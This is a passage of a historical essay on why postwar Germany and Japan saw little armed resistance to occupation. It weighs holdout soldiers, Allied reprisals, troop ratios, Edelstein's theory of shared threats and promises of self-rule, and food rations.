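| Shoichi Yokoi | Guam | Knew from about 1952 | Local men caught him in January 1972 |
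| Hiroo Onoda | Lubang, Philippines | Thought the leaflets were forgeries | His former commander relieved him in March 1974 |
| Teruo Nakamura | Morotai, Indonesia | Unclear | Indonesian soldiers seized him in December 1974 |

Onoda is the most famous of them and the best case for the argument. He was an intelligence officer trained in guerrilla warfare, and his superiors had sent him to Lubang in December 1944 with orders not to surrender and not to take his own life. In October 1945, he and three companions found a leaflet announcing the end of the war and decided it was false. Aircraft later dropped family photographs and letters, and his brother called to him through a loudspeaker, but Onoda found a flaw in each message. He read Japanese newspapers that searchers had left behind and took their reports of a prosperous country as proof that Japan was still in the war, since he had learned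 that the Japanese would all die before they accepted defeat. One companion walked away and surrendered in 1950. Filipinos killed the other two, in 1954 and 1972.

In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, went looking for Onoda and found him. Onoda told him he would stop fighting if his superior officer ordered it. The Japanese government located the officer, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller, and flew him to Lubang. Taniguchi read out an order ending Onoda's duties, and Onoda handed over a working rifle. By then Onoda and his men had killed about thirty islanders.

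The same thing happened with larger groups. Oba's men on Saipan and Yamaguchi's on Peleliu were still armed units under an officer, and Yamaguchi's had been attacking the American garrison as late as 1947. Only a high-ranking Japanese officer could get either group to surrender. On Anatahan, a volcanic island north of Saipan, about thirty castaways from sunken ships ignored the leaflets for years while some of the men killed one another, apparently over the one woman among them. The survivors finally believed their relatives. All of these people had been told by about 1946 that the war was over, but not by a messenger they trusted.

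Yokoi, by contrast, was a sergeant who hid in a hole he had dug on Guam and later admitted he had known for some twenty years that the war was over. He stayed hidden because he feared what would happen to him and the army had taught him that capture was a disgrace. An order from the emperor would have reassured him only if it also promised that nobody would kill or shame him. He was not resisting anyone, and neither his behaviour nor Ito's is much evidence of whether orders stop insurgencies.

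Nakamura may have been one of the soldiers who had no reliable news. He was an indigenous Taiwanese man, originally named Attun Palalin, who had served in a colonial volunteer unit and had lived alone since about 1956. Accounts of his motives give little detail, and loyalty to the Japanese emperor is not the obvious explanation.

### What a few men on islands can prove

The holdouts show that some soldiers would keep fighting without a trusted order and would stop when they got one, but not how many would have done so. Most stragglers gave up within months, often from hunger, and the famous ones who lasted for decades were presumably the most stubborn, frightened or isolated. Even if 3,500 servicemen had still been hiding in 1946, they would have been one in a thousand of those who were overseas at the surrender.

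Holdouts like Onoda were also in a very different situation from people in Japan. Onoda could not check whether the war had ended, and everyone he saw on Lubang was an enemy. A demobilised soldier in Osaka could see American jeeps in the street and ask his neighbours. He had a family to go back to and no orders to remain at his post. Civilians on the main islands had never been under military orders as Onoda was.

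A less famous group of soldiers is harder to reconcile with this argument. A few thousand Japanese in Indonesia, Vietnam and the Chinese province of Shanxi knew about the surrender and believed it, but went on fighting in other people's wars. Some joined the Indonesians against the Dutch or the Viet Minh against the French, and others served a Chinese warlord against the Communists. Their reasons included fear of war crimes trials, local wives, sympathy for the cause, and pressure from commanders to stay. The emperor had told them to lay down their arms, but they took them up again for someone who would feed them and could use their training, an offer nobody was making inside Japan.

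## The case for force and fear of reprisal

A demobilised soldier who ignored the emperor's order would also have faced the American army. On one view, Germans and Japanese did not resist mainly because attacking the occupiers looked suicidal and might bring reprisals against their families and neighbours.

Willard-Foster argues that the threat of force helped keep the peace, whereas the familiar account of the occupations emphasizes democracy, reconstruction and relief. She considers the early months, when the Americans were ready to use coercion, crucial to explaining the lack of resistance. An occupier whose threats deter resistance seldom has to carry them out, so later writers can easily mistake the population's fear for consent.

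This also makes the argument hard to test. But if fear was the main cause, people who considered fighting should have feared reprisals, and resistance should have grown as the troops went home.

### Curfews, camps and executions

According to Biddiscombe, Eisenhower ordered his armies to leave no town unoccupied and no pocket of German troops behind them. The Germans had left such gaps in Russia and Yugoslavia, where large partisan movements had grown up. Allied units kept turning back to clear out stragglers. In March 1945 the Americans activated an army, the Fifteenth, to garrison the Rhineland against sabotage.

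Under the occupation, German civilians had to obey a curfew and strict limits on travel. The Allies banned meetings of more than five people, as well as Boy Scout troops. Owners of hunting rifles had to hand them in, which left farmers unable to keep wild animals off their crops. The Allies also shut down the postal service and the newspapers, and censored both when they reopened.

In 1945 the Allies also interned several hundred thousand suspected Nazis. Holding them and the prisoners of war in camps was a use of force, although the absence of these men is usually treated as a result of defeat.

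Allied troops had orders to execute anyone in civilian clothes who fired on them or hid weapons, and they executed scores of Germans on these grounds in 1945. In Arnsberg and Freudenstadt, troops locked up the entire male population for a time.

These measures probably made underground work much harder, but they also affected people who had no wish to resist. On 20 May 1945 a crowd gathered in Cologne to welcome home concentration camp prisoners. It was the first big anti-Nazi demonstration of the occupation, and Allied military police dispersed it by firing over people's heads. In December 1946 the premier of Schleswig-Holstein, Theodor Steltzer, complained that fear of the Werwolf had led the Allies to build a "vast apparatus" of control. He thought it had convinced Germans that the Allies meant to destroy or enslave their country. If he was right, the controls also gave Germans more reason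 to resist.

### Friesoythe and other reprisals

The Allied command promised publicly to respect international law, but its pamphlet on guerrillas allowed commanders to take "stern measures" against civilians after an attack. British commanders disapproved of reprisals and carried out few, but American troops burned houses and sometimes whole villages. General George Patton wrote in his diary that his army had "removed" several towns near the Thuringian Forest after sniping and the ambush of a staff car. French and Moroccan soldiers sacked Marbach and destroyed part of it.

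The best-documented case is Friesoythe, a town of about 4,000 people in north-western Germany. A Canadian battalion captured it on 14 April 1945, after most of the inhabitants had left. During the fighting, German soldiers surprised the battalion's headquarters and killed its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Frederick Wigle. A rumour spread that a civilian had shot him, and the divisional commander, Major General Christopher Vokes, ordered his men to level the town. They burned it with flamethrowers and petrol and used the rubble to repair roads. By the town's count, 231 of its 381 houses were destroyed. Twenty civilians died in and around Friesoythe during the two days of fighting and the aftermath. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Christopher Vokes* quotes Vokes's later admission that he felt "no great remorse", although he had learned by then that uniformed soldiers had killed Wigle.

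The burning of Friesoythe had obvious faults as a deterrent. A threat works best when people know what will bring punishment and expect to be safe if they avoid it, but the townspeople were innocent of the killing. Vokes's chief staff officer also talked him out of announcing the reprisal to local civilians. Even so, a Canadian unit's war diary, quoted in Legion Magazine, recorded that civilians in Friesoythe were finding that "treachery does not pay". Germans in the next town may well have concluded the same, since they had no way to check the rumour about Wigle.

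### Why reprisals did not create more guerrillas

Reprisals often create the resistance they are supposed to prevent. Someone whose house has been burned has a grievance and less to lose, and if the army punishes guilty and innocent alike, he may be no safer at home than with the guerrillas. In Serbia in 1941 the German army ordered a hundred hostages shot for every soldier killed, and the Yugoslav partisans still grew into one of the strongest resistance movements in Europe. Some supporters of the Werwolf hoped for a similar effect, expecting Allied harshness to drive uncommitted Germans to the Nazi side.

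Biddiscombe found that fear of retaliation turned German civilians against the Werwolf. Captured members told Allied interrogators that they often had as much trouble evading civilians as Allied troops. Many civilians were tempted to attack or disarm them before they could bring trouble on the neighbourhood. Prisoners might have said this to please their captors, but an SS guerrilla band made a similar complaint in a written report to its own side. It said civilians were glad the war was over for them and barred their doors to soldiers who wanted to fight on. This complaint describes relief more than fear, so it supports the argument from exhaustion at least as well as the argument from fear.

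Germans differed from Serbs in two ways that probably mattered. First, a Serb who fled a reprisal could join an armed band that had some chance of protecting him, whereas the Werwolf could not protect anybody. Second, obedience usually brought safety in western Germany. The Western armies' reprisals mostly destroyed property and largely stopped when the fighting did, so a villager who reported a saboteur had good reason to think he was protecting his home. Reprisals may therefore be better at preventing a resistance movement than at ending an existing one.

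Some evidence also suggests that harsher treatment did not reduce resistance. Biddiscombe thinks that the Soviets and the French, whom he regards as the least benevolent occupiers, probably had the most trouble. Their harshness may have provoked resistance or been a response to it.

### Soldiers per inhabitant

RAND's *America's Role in Nation-Building* compares seven American-led operations, from Germany and Japan to Afghanistan. No American troops died in combat after the conflicts in Germany, Japan, Bosnia or Kosovo, but 43 did in Somalia and 30 in Afghanistan. The report concludes that forces with enough troops met little violent resistance, and that serious casualties occurred only where there were few troops relative to the population.

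The ratios for 1946 and 1947 in the table below are rough calculations based on populations of about 17 million for the American zone and 74 million, the prewar figure, for Japan.

| Place and date | Occupying troops | Troops per thousand inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| American sector of Germany, end of the war | About 1.6 million | About 100 |
| American zone of Germany, July 1946 | About 133,000 | About 8 |
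| Japan, end of 1945 | About 355,000 | About 5 |
| Japan, January 1947 | About 200,000 | Under 3 |

Germany at the end of the war, with its enormous garrison of one soldier for every ten inhabitants, fits RAND's conclusion very well. Japan fits it badly, because its ratio was about a quarter of Kosovo's and close to Somalia's. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density* notes that people who say an occupation had too few troops often have no standard to judge by. A common rule of thumb is twenty soldiers for every thousand inhabitants, and by that standard the occupation of Japan was dangerously short of troops from the beginning.

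RAND's researchers attribute the exception to the cooperation of the Japanese authorities, the homogeneity of the population and the scale of the defeat. This explanation is sensible, but it makes troop numbers only one of several causes.

Force is an even weaker explanation for the first weeks in Japan. MacArthur planned to have enough men in each of fourteen areas to put down any disturbance, but the main landings began only in September, when Japanese servicemen in the country still far outnumbered Americans. The Japanese army and navy ministries then demobilised their own men by mid-October, while American patrols supervised and searched for hidden weapons. The American troops there could not have forced several million armed men to demobilise. However, the Americans could have threatened to resume the bombing, however many troops had landed.

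### Why quiet survived the withdrawals

The American garrison in Germany shrank by more than nine-tenths in little over a year. The Allies also relaxed the rules, starting with the curfew and travel limits, and after the Potsdam Conference in the summer of 1945 they began to allow political activity. No uprising followed. Nor was there an uprising in Japan when the Americans moved all but one of their divisions from there to Korea in the summer of 1950.

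A defender of the argument from force can say that an occupier needs fewer soldiers once it has collected the weapons and locked up the likely leaders. Troops who could return quickly may also deter resistance. In July 1946 the US Constabulary, a mobile force with light armoured vehicles, took over policing the American zone. It patrolled, manned roadblocks and carried out surprise searches. The army planned for about one trooper to every 450 Germans. The Combat Studies Institute's *Mobility, Vigilance, and Justice* credits the force with bridging the gap between the victors and the defeated population.

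In July 1950, at the Americans' request, the Japanese government set up a National Police Reserve of up to 75,000 men to fill the gap left by the departing divisions. Local forces can deter rebels, but an occupier that relies on them already has a good deal of cooperation, which fear of foreign troops does not fully explain. According to *America's Role in Nation-Building*, MacArthur and the State Department had come to regard American soldiers in Japanese towns as an irritant rather than a source of stability by 1949.

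### Fearon and Laitin's study of Japan

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin offer a broader version of the argument, in which a capable state, not simply a large garrison, deters rebels. In earlier work they found that civil wars mostly start in poor countries. Between 1945 and 2010, 62 began in the poorest quarter of their country-by-year observations and two in the richest quarter. They think this is because richer states have the police and the information to stop a rebellion while it is small. *Civil War Non-Onsets* tests this idea against the history of Japan, which they selected at random from their data.

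Their statistical model gave Japan an above-average risk of civil war until 1964, and more than twice the world average at the end of the occupation. The estimate for 1960 was nearly 3 percent a year, about 50 percent above the average, so twice the average would be around 4 percent. Even in the riskiest years, then, the estimated odds were more than twenty to one in favour of peace. But a yearly risk of 3 or 4 percent over a dozen years amounts to roughly one chance in three, which is high enough to make the outcome worth explaining.

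Fearon and Laitin doubt that the Japanese were simply docile. They cite Roehner's incident counts and a disgruntled adviser to SCAP who complained that hoodlums controlled the streets. They also describe clashes between the police and the Korean and Formosan minorities. In January 1946 communists led 2,000 hungry people in a raid on a government food depot in Tokyo. In June 1949 communists and left-wing Koreans occupied a police station in Taira for four hours and raised a red flag over it.

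The occupation authorities stopped the largest of these movements. Communist-led unions had called a general strike for 1 February 1947, and MacArthur banned it the day before. American military police were ready to face an estimated two million angry workers, but the unions called off the strike. Fearon and Laitin think this show of power made the movement lose momentum.

The strike ban is good evidence that the occupiers could stop mass protest without firing a shot. It is weaker evidence about insurgency, because the strikers wanted higher pay and a new Japanese government and were not trying to drive out the Americans. They may have obeyed partly because they still hoped to gain something from the occupation.

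SCAP became much harsher in 1950. On 30 May a scuffle broke out at a communist rally near the Imperial Palace, and a few Americans suffered minor injuries. An occupation court sentenced eight people to between five and ten years in prison. MacArthur then had the government bar the Communist Party's twenty-four central committee members from public life, and he closed the party's newspaper the day after the Korean War began. About 22,000 people lost their jobs in the anti-communist purges.

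On 1 May 1952, three days after Japan regained independence, some 20,000 demonstrators tried to storm the plaza outside the palace. About 1,400 people were hurt, more than half of them police. The timing suggests that the occupation had been holding back some anger. The communists had also adopted a policy of armed struggle in 1951 and sent young members into mountain villages to build guerrilla bases. By then Japan had a capable police force of its own, which arrested many of them, but the villagers also gave them very little support and did not want to join them.

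### The contrast with southern Korea

Fearon and Laitin compare Japan with southern Korea, which the Americans also occupied in September 1945. Korea was even more homogeneous than Japan, but protests there grew into a rebellion on the island of Cheju in 1948, which spread to the mainland that October when soldiers mutinied at Yosu. Fearon and Laitin attribute the difference largely to how strong the two occupation administrations were. MacArthur had enormous authority and used it to support a single government, whereas General John Hodge, the American commander in Korea, had limited resources and an unclear mandate.

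Troop numbers probably do not explain the difference. In late 1945 Hodge had more than 70,000 men for some 16 million people, a ratio close to MacArthur's. But he had no established Korean government to work through, and many Koreans hated the police for having served their Japanese colonial rulers. Koreans had also expected independence in 1945 and got a divided country instead, with a communist government forming in the north. The comparison supports the view that a working state mattered, but the two occupations differed in too many other ways to separate the effect of the state's strength from that of people's reasons for rebelling.

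Fear may have mattered most among the people who ran the Japanese state. When the cabinet balked at the Americans' draft constitution in February 1946, one of MacArthur's generals, Courtney Whitney, warned that accepting it was the only way to protect the emperor from trial. *To Dictate the Peace* (Marcum 2015), a study of 137 occupations, argues that an occupier's success depends partly on how much the local elite stands to lose by complying. By complying, Japanese ministers could preserve the monarchy, which they might have lost by refusing. Threatening a few dozen officials could therefore secure the cooperation of the whole bureaucracy and the police, which helps explain why the occupation needed so few foreign soldiers.

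Fearon and Laitin concede that the occupation might not have been strong enough if hostility to the Americans had been deeper and more widespread. They also cannot rule out that the Japanese had fewer grievances than people in countries that fell into civil war. This concession matters because the Japanese police and officials who supplied most of the state's strength came from the same population.

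## The case for the Soviet threat and the promise of self-rule

Germans and Japanese who disliked the Western armies may also have chosen not to resist because they saw the Soviet army as the alternative, or because they expected to govern themselves again one day. If these reasons mattered, they should have mattered most in the later years, when the prisoners were home, the garrisons were small and the initial exhaustion had worn off.

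Edelstein makes both reasons part of a general theory based on a dilemma. An occupier usually needs years to turn a defeated enemy into a state that will not threaten it again. But the longer its troops stay, the more they provoke nationalists in the occupied country, and the more people at home want them back. Most occupiers therefore leave too early or stay when the benefits do not justify it. Edelstein's later book, which covers 26 cases, centres on the same dilemma.

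He thinks three conditions can give an occupier more time. The occupied people have to see a need for the occupation, usually because war has wrecked their country. They and the occupier have to fear the same outside enemy. They also have to believe the occupier will hand power to an independent government of their own.

A shared external enemy gives the occupied population a reason to put up with troops who protect it, and gives the occupier a reason to keep paying for a country it does not want a rival to have. A threat from inside the country tends to have the opposite effect, because some factions will see the occupier as an obstacle.

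### Twenty-four occupations

To test the theory, Edelstein looked for occupations after every war since 1815 in a standard list, then added others from the historical record. Of the 24 cases, he rated seven as successes, four as mixed and thirteen as failures. One of the 24, Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza, was still under way. Six of the successes began between 1943 and 1945, in Italy, western Austria, West Germany, Japan, the Ryukyu Islands (which include Okinawa) and Soviet-occupied North Korea. The seventh was the Allied occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat.

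| Edelstein's rating | Cases | Successes | Mixed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population needed help: yes | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Population needed help: partly | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Population needed help: no | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared outside threat | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Threat from inside the country | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| No threat | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Promise to leave: high credibility | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
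| Promise to leave: medium credibility | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Promise to leave: low credibility | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

No occupation failed where there was a shared outside threat, which Edelstein considers the most striking pattern. Occupations never succeeded where people had little reason to believe the occupier would leave.

But the seven cases with a shared threat are hardly separate tests, because they all resulted from the same war and continued into the same Cold War. He also gave West Germany, Italy and western Austria his top rating on the other two conditions, so we cannot tell from the numbers which condition led to success. He rates France after 1815 and the Rhineland after 1918 identically on all three conditions (a population that needed help, no outside threat and a credible promise), yet he counts France as a success and the Rhineland as a failure, so something outside the theory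 must account for the difference.

Edelstein acknowledges that there are too few cases for the usual statistical test. He also calls his ratings of success and failure inherently subjective, though he thinks that changing a few borderline ones would not alter the pattern. Deciding whether a country shared a threat with its occupier also takes judgement. He decided that South Korea did because many Korean politicians agreed with the Americans about communism, although the Korean public was more sceptical. Hindsight is another problem, since anyone who rates the American promise to West Germany already knows that the Americans kept it. Edelstein also concedes that his three conditions are effects of success as well as causes. For example, a year without trouble could have persuaded people to trust the occupiers.

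Edelstein's choice of cases also limits his results. Besides annexations, he leaves out wartime occupations such as Germany's in France, because the occupier meant to stay. He also excludes Soviet control of Eastern Europe, partly because it would be hard to name a date before 1989 when it ended. These exclusions follow from his definition, but they remove most cases in which a ruthless power held a country for years without a believable promise to leave. His list is therefore little help in judging whether fear can replace trust.

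His "success" also differs from the absence of an insurgency. He counts the Soviet occupation of eastern Austria as a failure because Austrian voters rejected communism, although the Soviets faced no insurgency there. Someone studying why occupied people take up arms would sort the 24 cases differently.

### Fear of the Soviet army

The shared threat in Edelstein's account is mostly the Cold War, which came after the quiet had begun. In the summer of 1945 the Americans and the Soviets were still allies. In early July American troops handed over Leipzig, Weimar and a large part of central Germany, which they had captured, to the Soviets, as the Allies had agreed. Nobody there could have thought the Americans had come to protect Germans from Stalin. Even in September 1946, the American Secretary of State, Byrnes (1946), said in *Stuttgart Speech ("Speech of Hope")* that Germany should not become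 "a pawn or a partner" in a military struggle between East and West. The Soviet blockade of Berlin, which did most to turn the Americans into protectors, began in June 1948, when western Germany had already been quiet for three years.

However, Germans could fear the Soviet army without any American agreement. Biddiscombe thinks this fear was already undermining the Werwolf in the spring of 1945. He argues that the plan made no sense in western Germany, because only the Western Allies could keep the Soviets out. Every day that guerrillas delayed the Americans gave the Soviet army more time to advance west. Biddiscombe infers this from the military situation and gives no survey of what ordinary people thought. But the flight of soldiers and refugees in the last weeks of the war supports him, because people who had walked across half of Germany to reach the American lines had little reason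 to shoot at Americans.

Fear of the Soviets cannot have been necessary to prevent an insurgency, because the Germans who lived under Soviet occupation did not mount one either. In the western zones it was probably one of several reasons not to fight. Its effect on people's opinions is easier to see. John McCloy, the American High Commissioner in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, recalled that in Berlin "we could do no wrong", whereas in the American zone people were apt to criticise. Edelstein quotes him to show that the occupiers were more welcome where the threat was closest. But there is no sign that the critics in the zone were readier than Berliners to attack American soldiers, so the threat may have done more for the Americans' popularity than for their safety.

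The Japanese had also seen the Soviet army overrun Manchuria, southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands in August 1945, and take some 600,000 Japanese to labour camps. Stalin asked Truman for the northern half of Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island, and Truman refused. Shigeru Yoshida, the prime minister for most of the occupation, later wrote that Soviet troops would have turned Hokkaido into another East Germany, and that the Japanese had "abundant reason" to thank MacArthur for keeping them out. Edelstein, following the historian John Dower, suspects that Yoshida's gratitude was misplaced because Stalin cared more about Europe.

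Who believed in the danger matters more here than whether it was real. Yoshida was a conservative who had tied his country to the United States, and he wrote long after the events, so his memoirs are better evidence about Japan's leaders than about its demobilised soldiers. Those leaders had feared communism since before the surrender. In February 1945 a former prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, warned the emperor that a communist revolution was a greater danger than defeat. This fear gave such men a motive to cooperate with the Americans from the first day, which helps explain why the Japanese state worked so smoothly for its occupiers.

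For the Japanese left, the Soviet threat made the occupation less acceptable. Many leftists and liberals at first saw the Americans as an army of liberation. They lost that faith after 1947, when Washington began to treat Japan as a base against communism and to drop some of its reforms, a change known as the "reverse course". By 1951, the Japanese most inclined to use violence were the communists who tried to set up guerrilla bases. They did not see the Soviet Union as a threat, so fear of it could not have restrained them.

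### What the Allies promised

Before Japan surrendered, the Allies promised in writing that their occupation would end. The U.S. State Department's text of the Potsdam Declaration, *Proclamation by the Heads of Governments* (1945), provided for the occupation of "points in Japanese territory" until the Allies had proof that Japan could no longer make war. The troops would leave once the Allies had achieved their aims and the Japanese people had freely chosen a "peacefully inclined and responsible government". The Allies also promised to let disarmed soldiers go home to "lead peaceful and productive lives", which mattered to the men who could have formed a resistance.

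The declaration contained no date, and the Allies would judge whether Japan had met the conditions. Edelstein thinks a conditional promise like this works better than a deadline. An occupier in firm control loses little by missing a deadline, so people have no strong reason to believe it will leave on time. If they do believe it, opponents of the occupation can wait for it to end. A conditional promise gives them a reason to cooperate now.

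The Allies made Germany no comparable offer and did not tell Germans what would have to happen before the armies left. Under an American text of the political principles for Germany, in the U.S. State Department's records of the Potsdam conference, there was to be no central German government "for the time being". The conference report of 2 August 1945 (Truman Library, 1945) postponed the German peace settlement until there was a German government "adequate for the purpose". Readers could infer that the Allies expected such a government to exist one day, but this was not a promise to leave.

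In 1945 Japan had a promise of self-rule and Germany did not, so the theory predicts that they would behave differently, but both stayed quiet. Such a promise therefore cannot have been necessary during the first year, although it may well have helped in Japan, particularly with officers who had expected the Allies to abolish the state they served.

### Elections, the Basic Law and the peace treaty

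Germans began voting before the Allies promised them self-rule. Another paper among the Potsdam records of the U.S. State Department urged the occupiers to let Germans elect local officials soon, because the Nazis were still reeling from defeat and because the Americans had not chosen their appointees altogether wisely. Villages and small towns in the American zone voted in January 1946, and more than four in five eligible voters took part. Elections for larger towns, state assemblies and state constitutions followed within the year. Japan held a general election in April 1946, in which women voted for the first time.

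In Stuttgart that September, Byrnes told Germans that they should now have the main responsibility for running their own affairs. Under his plan, the heads of the state governments would form a national council and draft a federal constitution, an elected convention would complete it, and the German people would ratify it. Byrnes complained that the four-power Control Council was "neither governing Germany nor allowing Germany to govern itself". He also said that people would judge the Allies by performance and not by promises.

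By that standard the Americans did fairly well, though the result was not quite what Byrnes had described. The Basic Law, the constitution of May 1949, covered only the three western zones. A council chosen by the state parliaments wrote it, and those parliaments ratified it without a popular vote because German leaders did not want to make the country's division look permanent. The Western powers kept control of foreign policy and disarmament, and could take back full authority in an emergency.

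Japan waited longer for its sovereignty, then got it all at once. In The World and Japan Database's *Treaty of Peace with Japan* (1951), signed in San Francisco, the Allies recognised the full sovereignty of the Japanese people and agreed to withdraw their occupation forces within 90 days. The same article made a large exception by allowing foreign troops to remain under separate agreements. Japan signed one with the United States that day, and as Time had reported, it let the Americans keep air, sea and land bases. The preamble to The World and Japan Database's *Security Treaty Between Japan and the United States of America* (1951) justified the bases by citing the danger to a disarmed Japan from "irresponsible militarism", a phrase the Potsdam Declaration had applied to Japan's own leaders.

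The Americans therefore kept their promise to end the occupation, but many of their soldiers stayed in Japan. Some Japanese felt cheated. The soldiers' presence was one grievance of the demonstrators who fought police outside the Imperial Palace on 1 May 1952. Far larger crowds protested in 1960 when the government revised the security treaty, but even these protests did not lead to an insurgency.

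Okinawa was worse off, because Article 3 of the peace treaty let the United States keep full powers over the Ryukyus with no end date. The islands were not returned to Japan until 1972. If the lack of resistance depended on a believable promise of early self-rule, Okinawans had the best reason of any Japanese to rebel. Edelstein describes their resistance as mostly passive. The worst violence was probably a riot in the town of Koza in December 1970, when a crowd burned dozens of American cars. Okinawa is a poor test in one respect, since guerrillas would have had almost nowhere to hide on a small island covered with bases. It still suggests that people can live for a long time with a promise that is repeatedly put off, and Edelstein rates the American promise there as only moderately credible.

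### Why anyone believed the Americans

Occupiers' promises to leave are usually unreliable. By one count that Edelstein cites, the British government declared nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that it intended to leave Egypt, but its troops did not leave until the 1950s. *Concluding Conquest*, a dissertation on why states end occupations, gives a rough idea of how often more recent occupations have ended. It counts 42 begun after the Second World War, of which 29 have ended and 13 continue.

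The American promise to leave was more credible, even to people who did not trust American goodwill, because the Americans visibly wanted to go. Roosevelt told Stalin at Yalta in February 1945 that he did not expect American troops to stay in Europe much more than two years. Germans knew nothing of that conversation, but they could see the garrison shrinking month by month. In January 1946 American soldiers in Manila, Frankfurt and other cities demonstrated because the army was not sending them home fast enough. American leaders had expected to be in Japan for no more than two or three years, and in March 1947 MacArthur said publicly that it was time to discuss a peace treaty.

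Many people in western Germany, though, wanted the Americans to stop governing them but keep their army there, because the Soviet army would still be next door. This is why Byrnes's most quoted words at Stuttgart were a promise to remain: "We are not withdrawing. We are staying here." The memory of America's refusal to join the League of Nations in 1919 made that hard to believe, and Byrnes admitted that the refusal had been a mistake. A month later in France, Byrnes argued in *Address by Secretary of State Byrnes* (1946) that the pledge would outlast a change of government because both Republicans and Democrats supported it.

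Edelstein rates the American promise to leave as highly credible in West Germany and only moderately credible in Japan, although Japan had the stronger written promise in 1945. He reaches this ranking because he rates each occupation as a whole. His main evidence for West Germany is the founding of the Federal Republic in 1949 and the involvement of several powers, which made it harder for any one of them to keep the country for itself. Those facts can help explain why prisoners who returned in 1947 or 1949 joined political parties and not an underground army, but they cannot explain why there was so little resistance in the summer of 1945.

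### Later studies of compliance and control

Marcum later studied 137 occupations that followed wars between states from 1815 to 2003, more than five times as many as Edelstein studied. Marcum thinks an occupier can overcome local leaders' reluctance to comply by "dictating", or leaving them only the choice to accept or refuse its terms. The most hostile leaders then reveal themselves by refusing, and the occupier can work with the rest.

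Marcum challenges earlier theories with the occupation of France from 1815 to 1818. France faced no outside threat, and the occupying army deliberately avoided coercion, yet the French government complied with expensive demands. A successful occupation therefore does not require a shared enemy, even if most of Edelstein's successes had one.

Marcum's case study of Japan also makes the partnership against the Soviet Union look less harmonious. Japanese politicians resisted the Americans over the constitution, economic stabilisation and, from 1950, rearmament. If the two governments had feared the Soviets equally, rearmament should have been the easiest demand to agree on. Yoshida wanted American protection but did not want to pay for a large army of his own. Marcum studies whether governments comply, though, and a government can comply while its people revolt, as happened to the Americans'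 Korean allies in 1948.

Mathewson (2013), in *An Occupation with Democratization*, closely compared four cases: Germany after each world war, Japan and South Korea. He found that democracies set up under occupation were more likely to survive when there was an outside threat and the occupier credibly protected the new government against it. This supports Edelstein's account of the later years, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of the threat from everything else that West Germany and Japan had in common. The study is about whether democracy survived, though, and a democracy can collapse without anyone having fought the occupier. Mathewson also found that it helped if the occupier provided the population with goods besides security, and in 1945 hungry people probably cared much more about food than about a constitution.

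## The case for food and economic aid

Writers on the occupations make two arguments about food, often without distinguishing them. One is that the occupiers won people's consent by feeding them and later by paying to rebuild their economies. The other is that people were so hungry that looking for food left them without the time or strength to resist. Both can hardly be true of the same town in the same month, because people fed well enough to be won over would not have been too hungry to resist.

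### What people had to eat

Officials usually quoted the German ration for a "normal consumer", which The Spectator's *Germany's Food* defines as an adult who did not do heavy work. Miners and nursing mothers got more. The table gives the lowest official rations, in calories a day.

| Period | American and British zones | Soviet zone |
|---|---|---|
| May–September 1945 | 1,000–1,200 | No figure |
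| September 1945–February 1946 | 1,380–1,580 | 940–1,114 |
| March–October 1946 | 1,015–1,235 | 940–1,114 |
| October 1946–March 1947 | 1,330–1,550 | 1,114–1,288 |
| March 1947–March 1948 | 1,100–1,400 | 1,338–1,520 |
| April–June 1948 | 1,350–1,760 | 1,338–1,520 |
| July–September 1948 | 1,830–1,990 | 1,338–1,520 |
| October 1948–March 1949 | 1,830–1,990 | 1,528–1,588 |

The French zone probably had the lowest rations of the four. Knowles's *Germany 1945-1949* reports that people in Britain, where food was still rationed, averaged about 2,800 calories a day.

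Shops could not always supply these rations in full. Hansard (1946) records that John Hynd, the British minister for Germany, told Parliament in November 1946 that the ration in both zones had been 1,550 calories since 14 October, but that the British had great difficulty meeting it. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection, dates the return to 1,550 calories in Hamburg and the British zone's other large cities to the following spring. Averages could also overstate the ordinary ration. Hynd's figure of 1,750 calories for January 1947, in Hansard (1947), included the extra food that heavy workers received.

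On the other hand, most people ate more than their ration. *Winter*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the occupation, lists the contents of the 1,500-calorie daily ration of November 1945, most of which came from five and a half slices of bread and three potatoes. The ration soon rose to 1,550 calories, and with black-market purchases people probably ate about 1,900. Even so, normal consumers were up to 20 percent underweight. Interned Nazis, who included some of the most likely leaders of a resistance, got 2,200 calories a day in the camps and had grown slightly fat.

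The winter of 1946–47 was much worse than the one before. Rivers and canals froze, so barges could not move coal, and trains could not make up the difference. In Cologne, Cardinal Josef Frings told his congregation on New Year's Eve that it was acceptable to take what they needed to stay alive if they could not get it by working or asking. Germans soon used his name as a verb for stealing coal.

Japan's worst shortage came earlier than Germany's. The 1945 rice harvest was about a third below normal, and Japan had lost Korea and Taiwan, which used to send it rice. The basic daily ration was about 300 grams of rice or a substitute, a little over 1,000 calories, and by the spring of 1946 deliveries in Tokyo were often more than ten days late. City families took trains to the villages to trade clothes for sweet potatoes. They called this a "bamboo-shoot life" because they gave up their possessions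 bit by bit, the way a bamboo shoot is peeled in layers. Yoshitada Yamaguchi, a Tokyo judge who tried black-market cases, decided to live on his legal ration and died of malnutrition in October 1947.

### Relief to prevent disease and unrest

The Americans did not at first intend to use food aid to win support. JCS 1067, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's April 1945 directive for the American zone of Germany, forbade the military governor to take steps to rehabilitate the German economy. He could import relief supplies only to prevent starvation, widespread disease or unrest that would endanger the occupying forces. The directive remained in force until July 1947.

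Fear of guerrillas helped produce this policy. As Biddiscombe recounts, Eisenhower warned Washington in August 1944 that the German army might never surrender as a whole and that he might find chaos and guerrilla fighting. In those conditions, he argued, his forces could not save the German economy and should not take responsibility for it. His view strengthened the officials there who wanted a harsh peace.

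A year later, the same fear of armed resistance became a reason to feed the Germans. In June 1945 the Allies suspected that they had not found all the weapons Nazi commandos had buried. "If they're hungry this winter," one Allied officer told the *New York Times*, "they'll dig up the guns and start shooting." That month an Allied mission on the coal shortage said it might become necessary "to preserve order by shooting". In October Eisenhower and his chief of staff thought incidents likely enough to order military government to warn German officials that their communities would be held responsible for any attacks.

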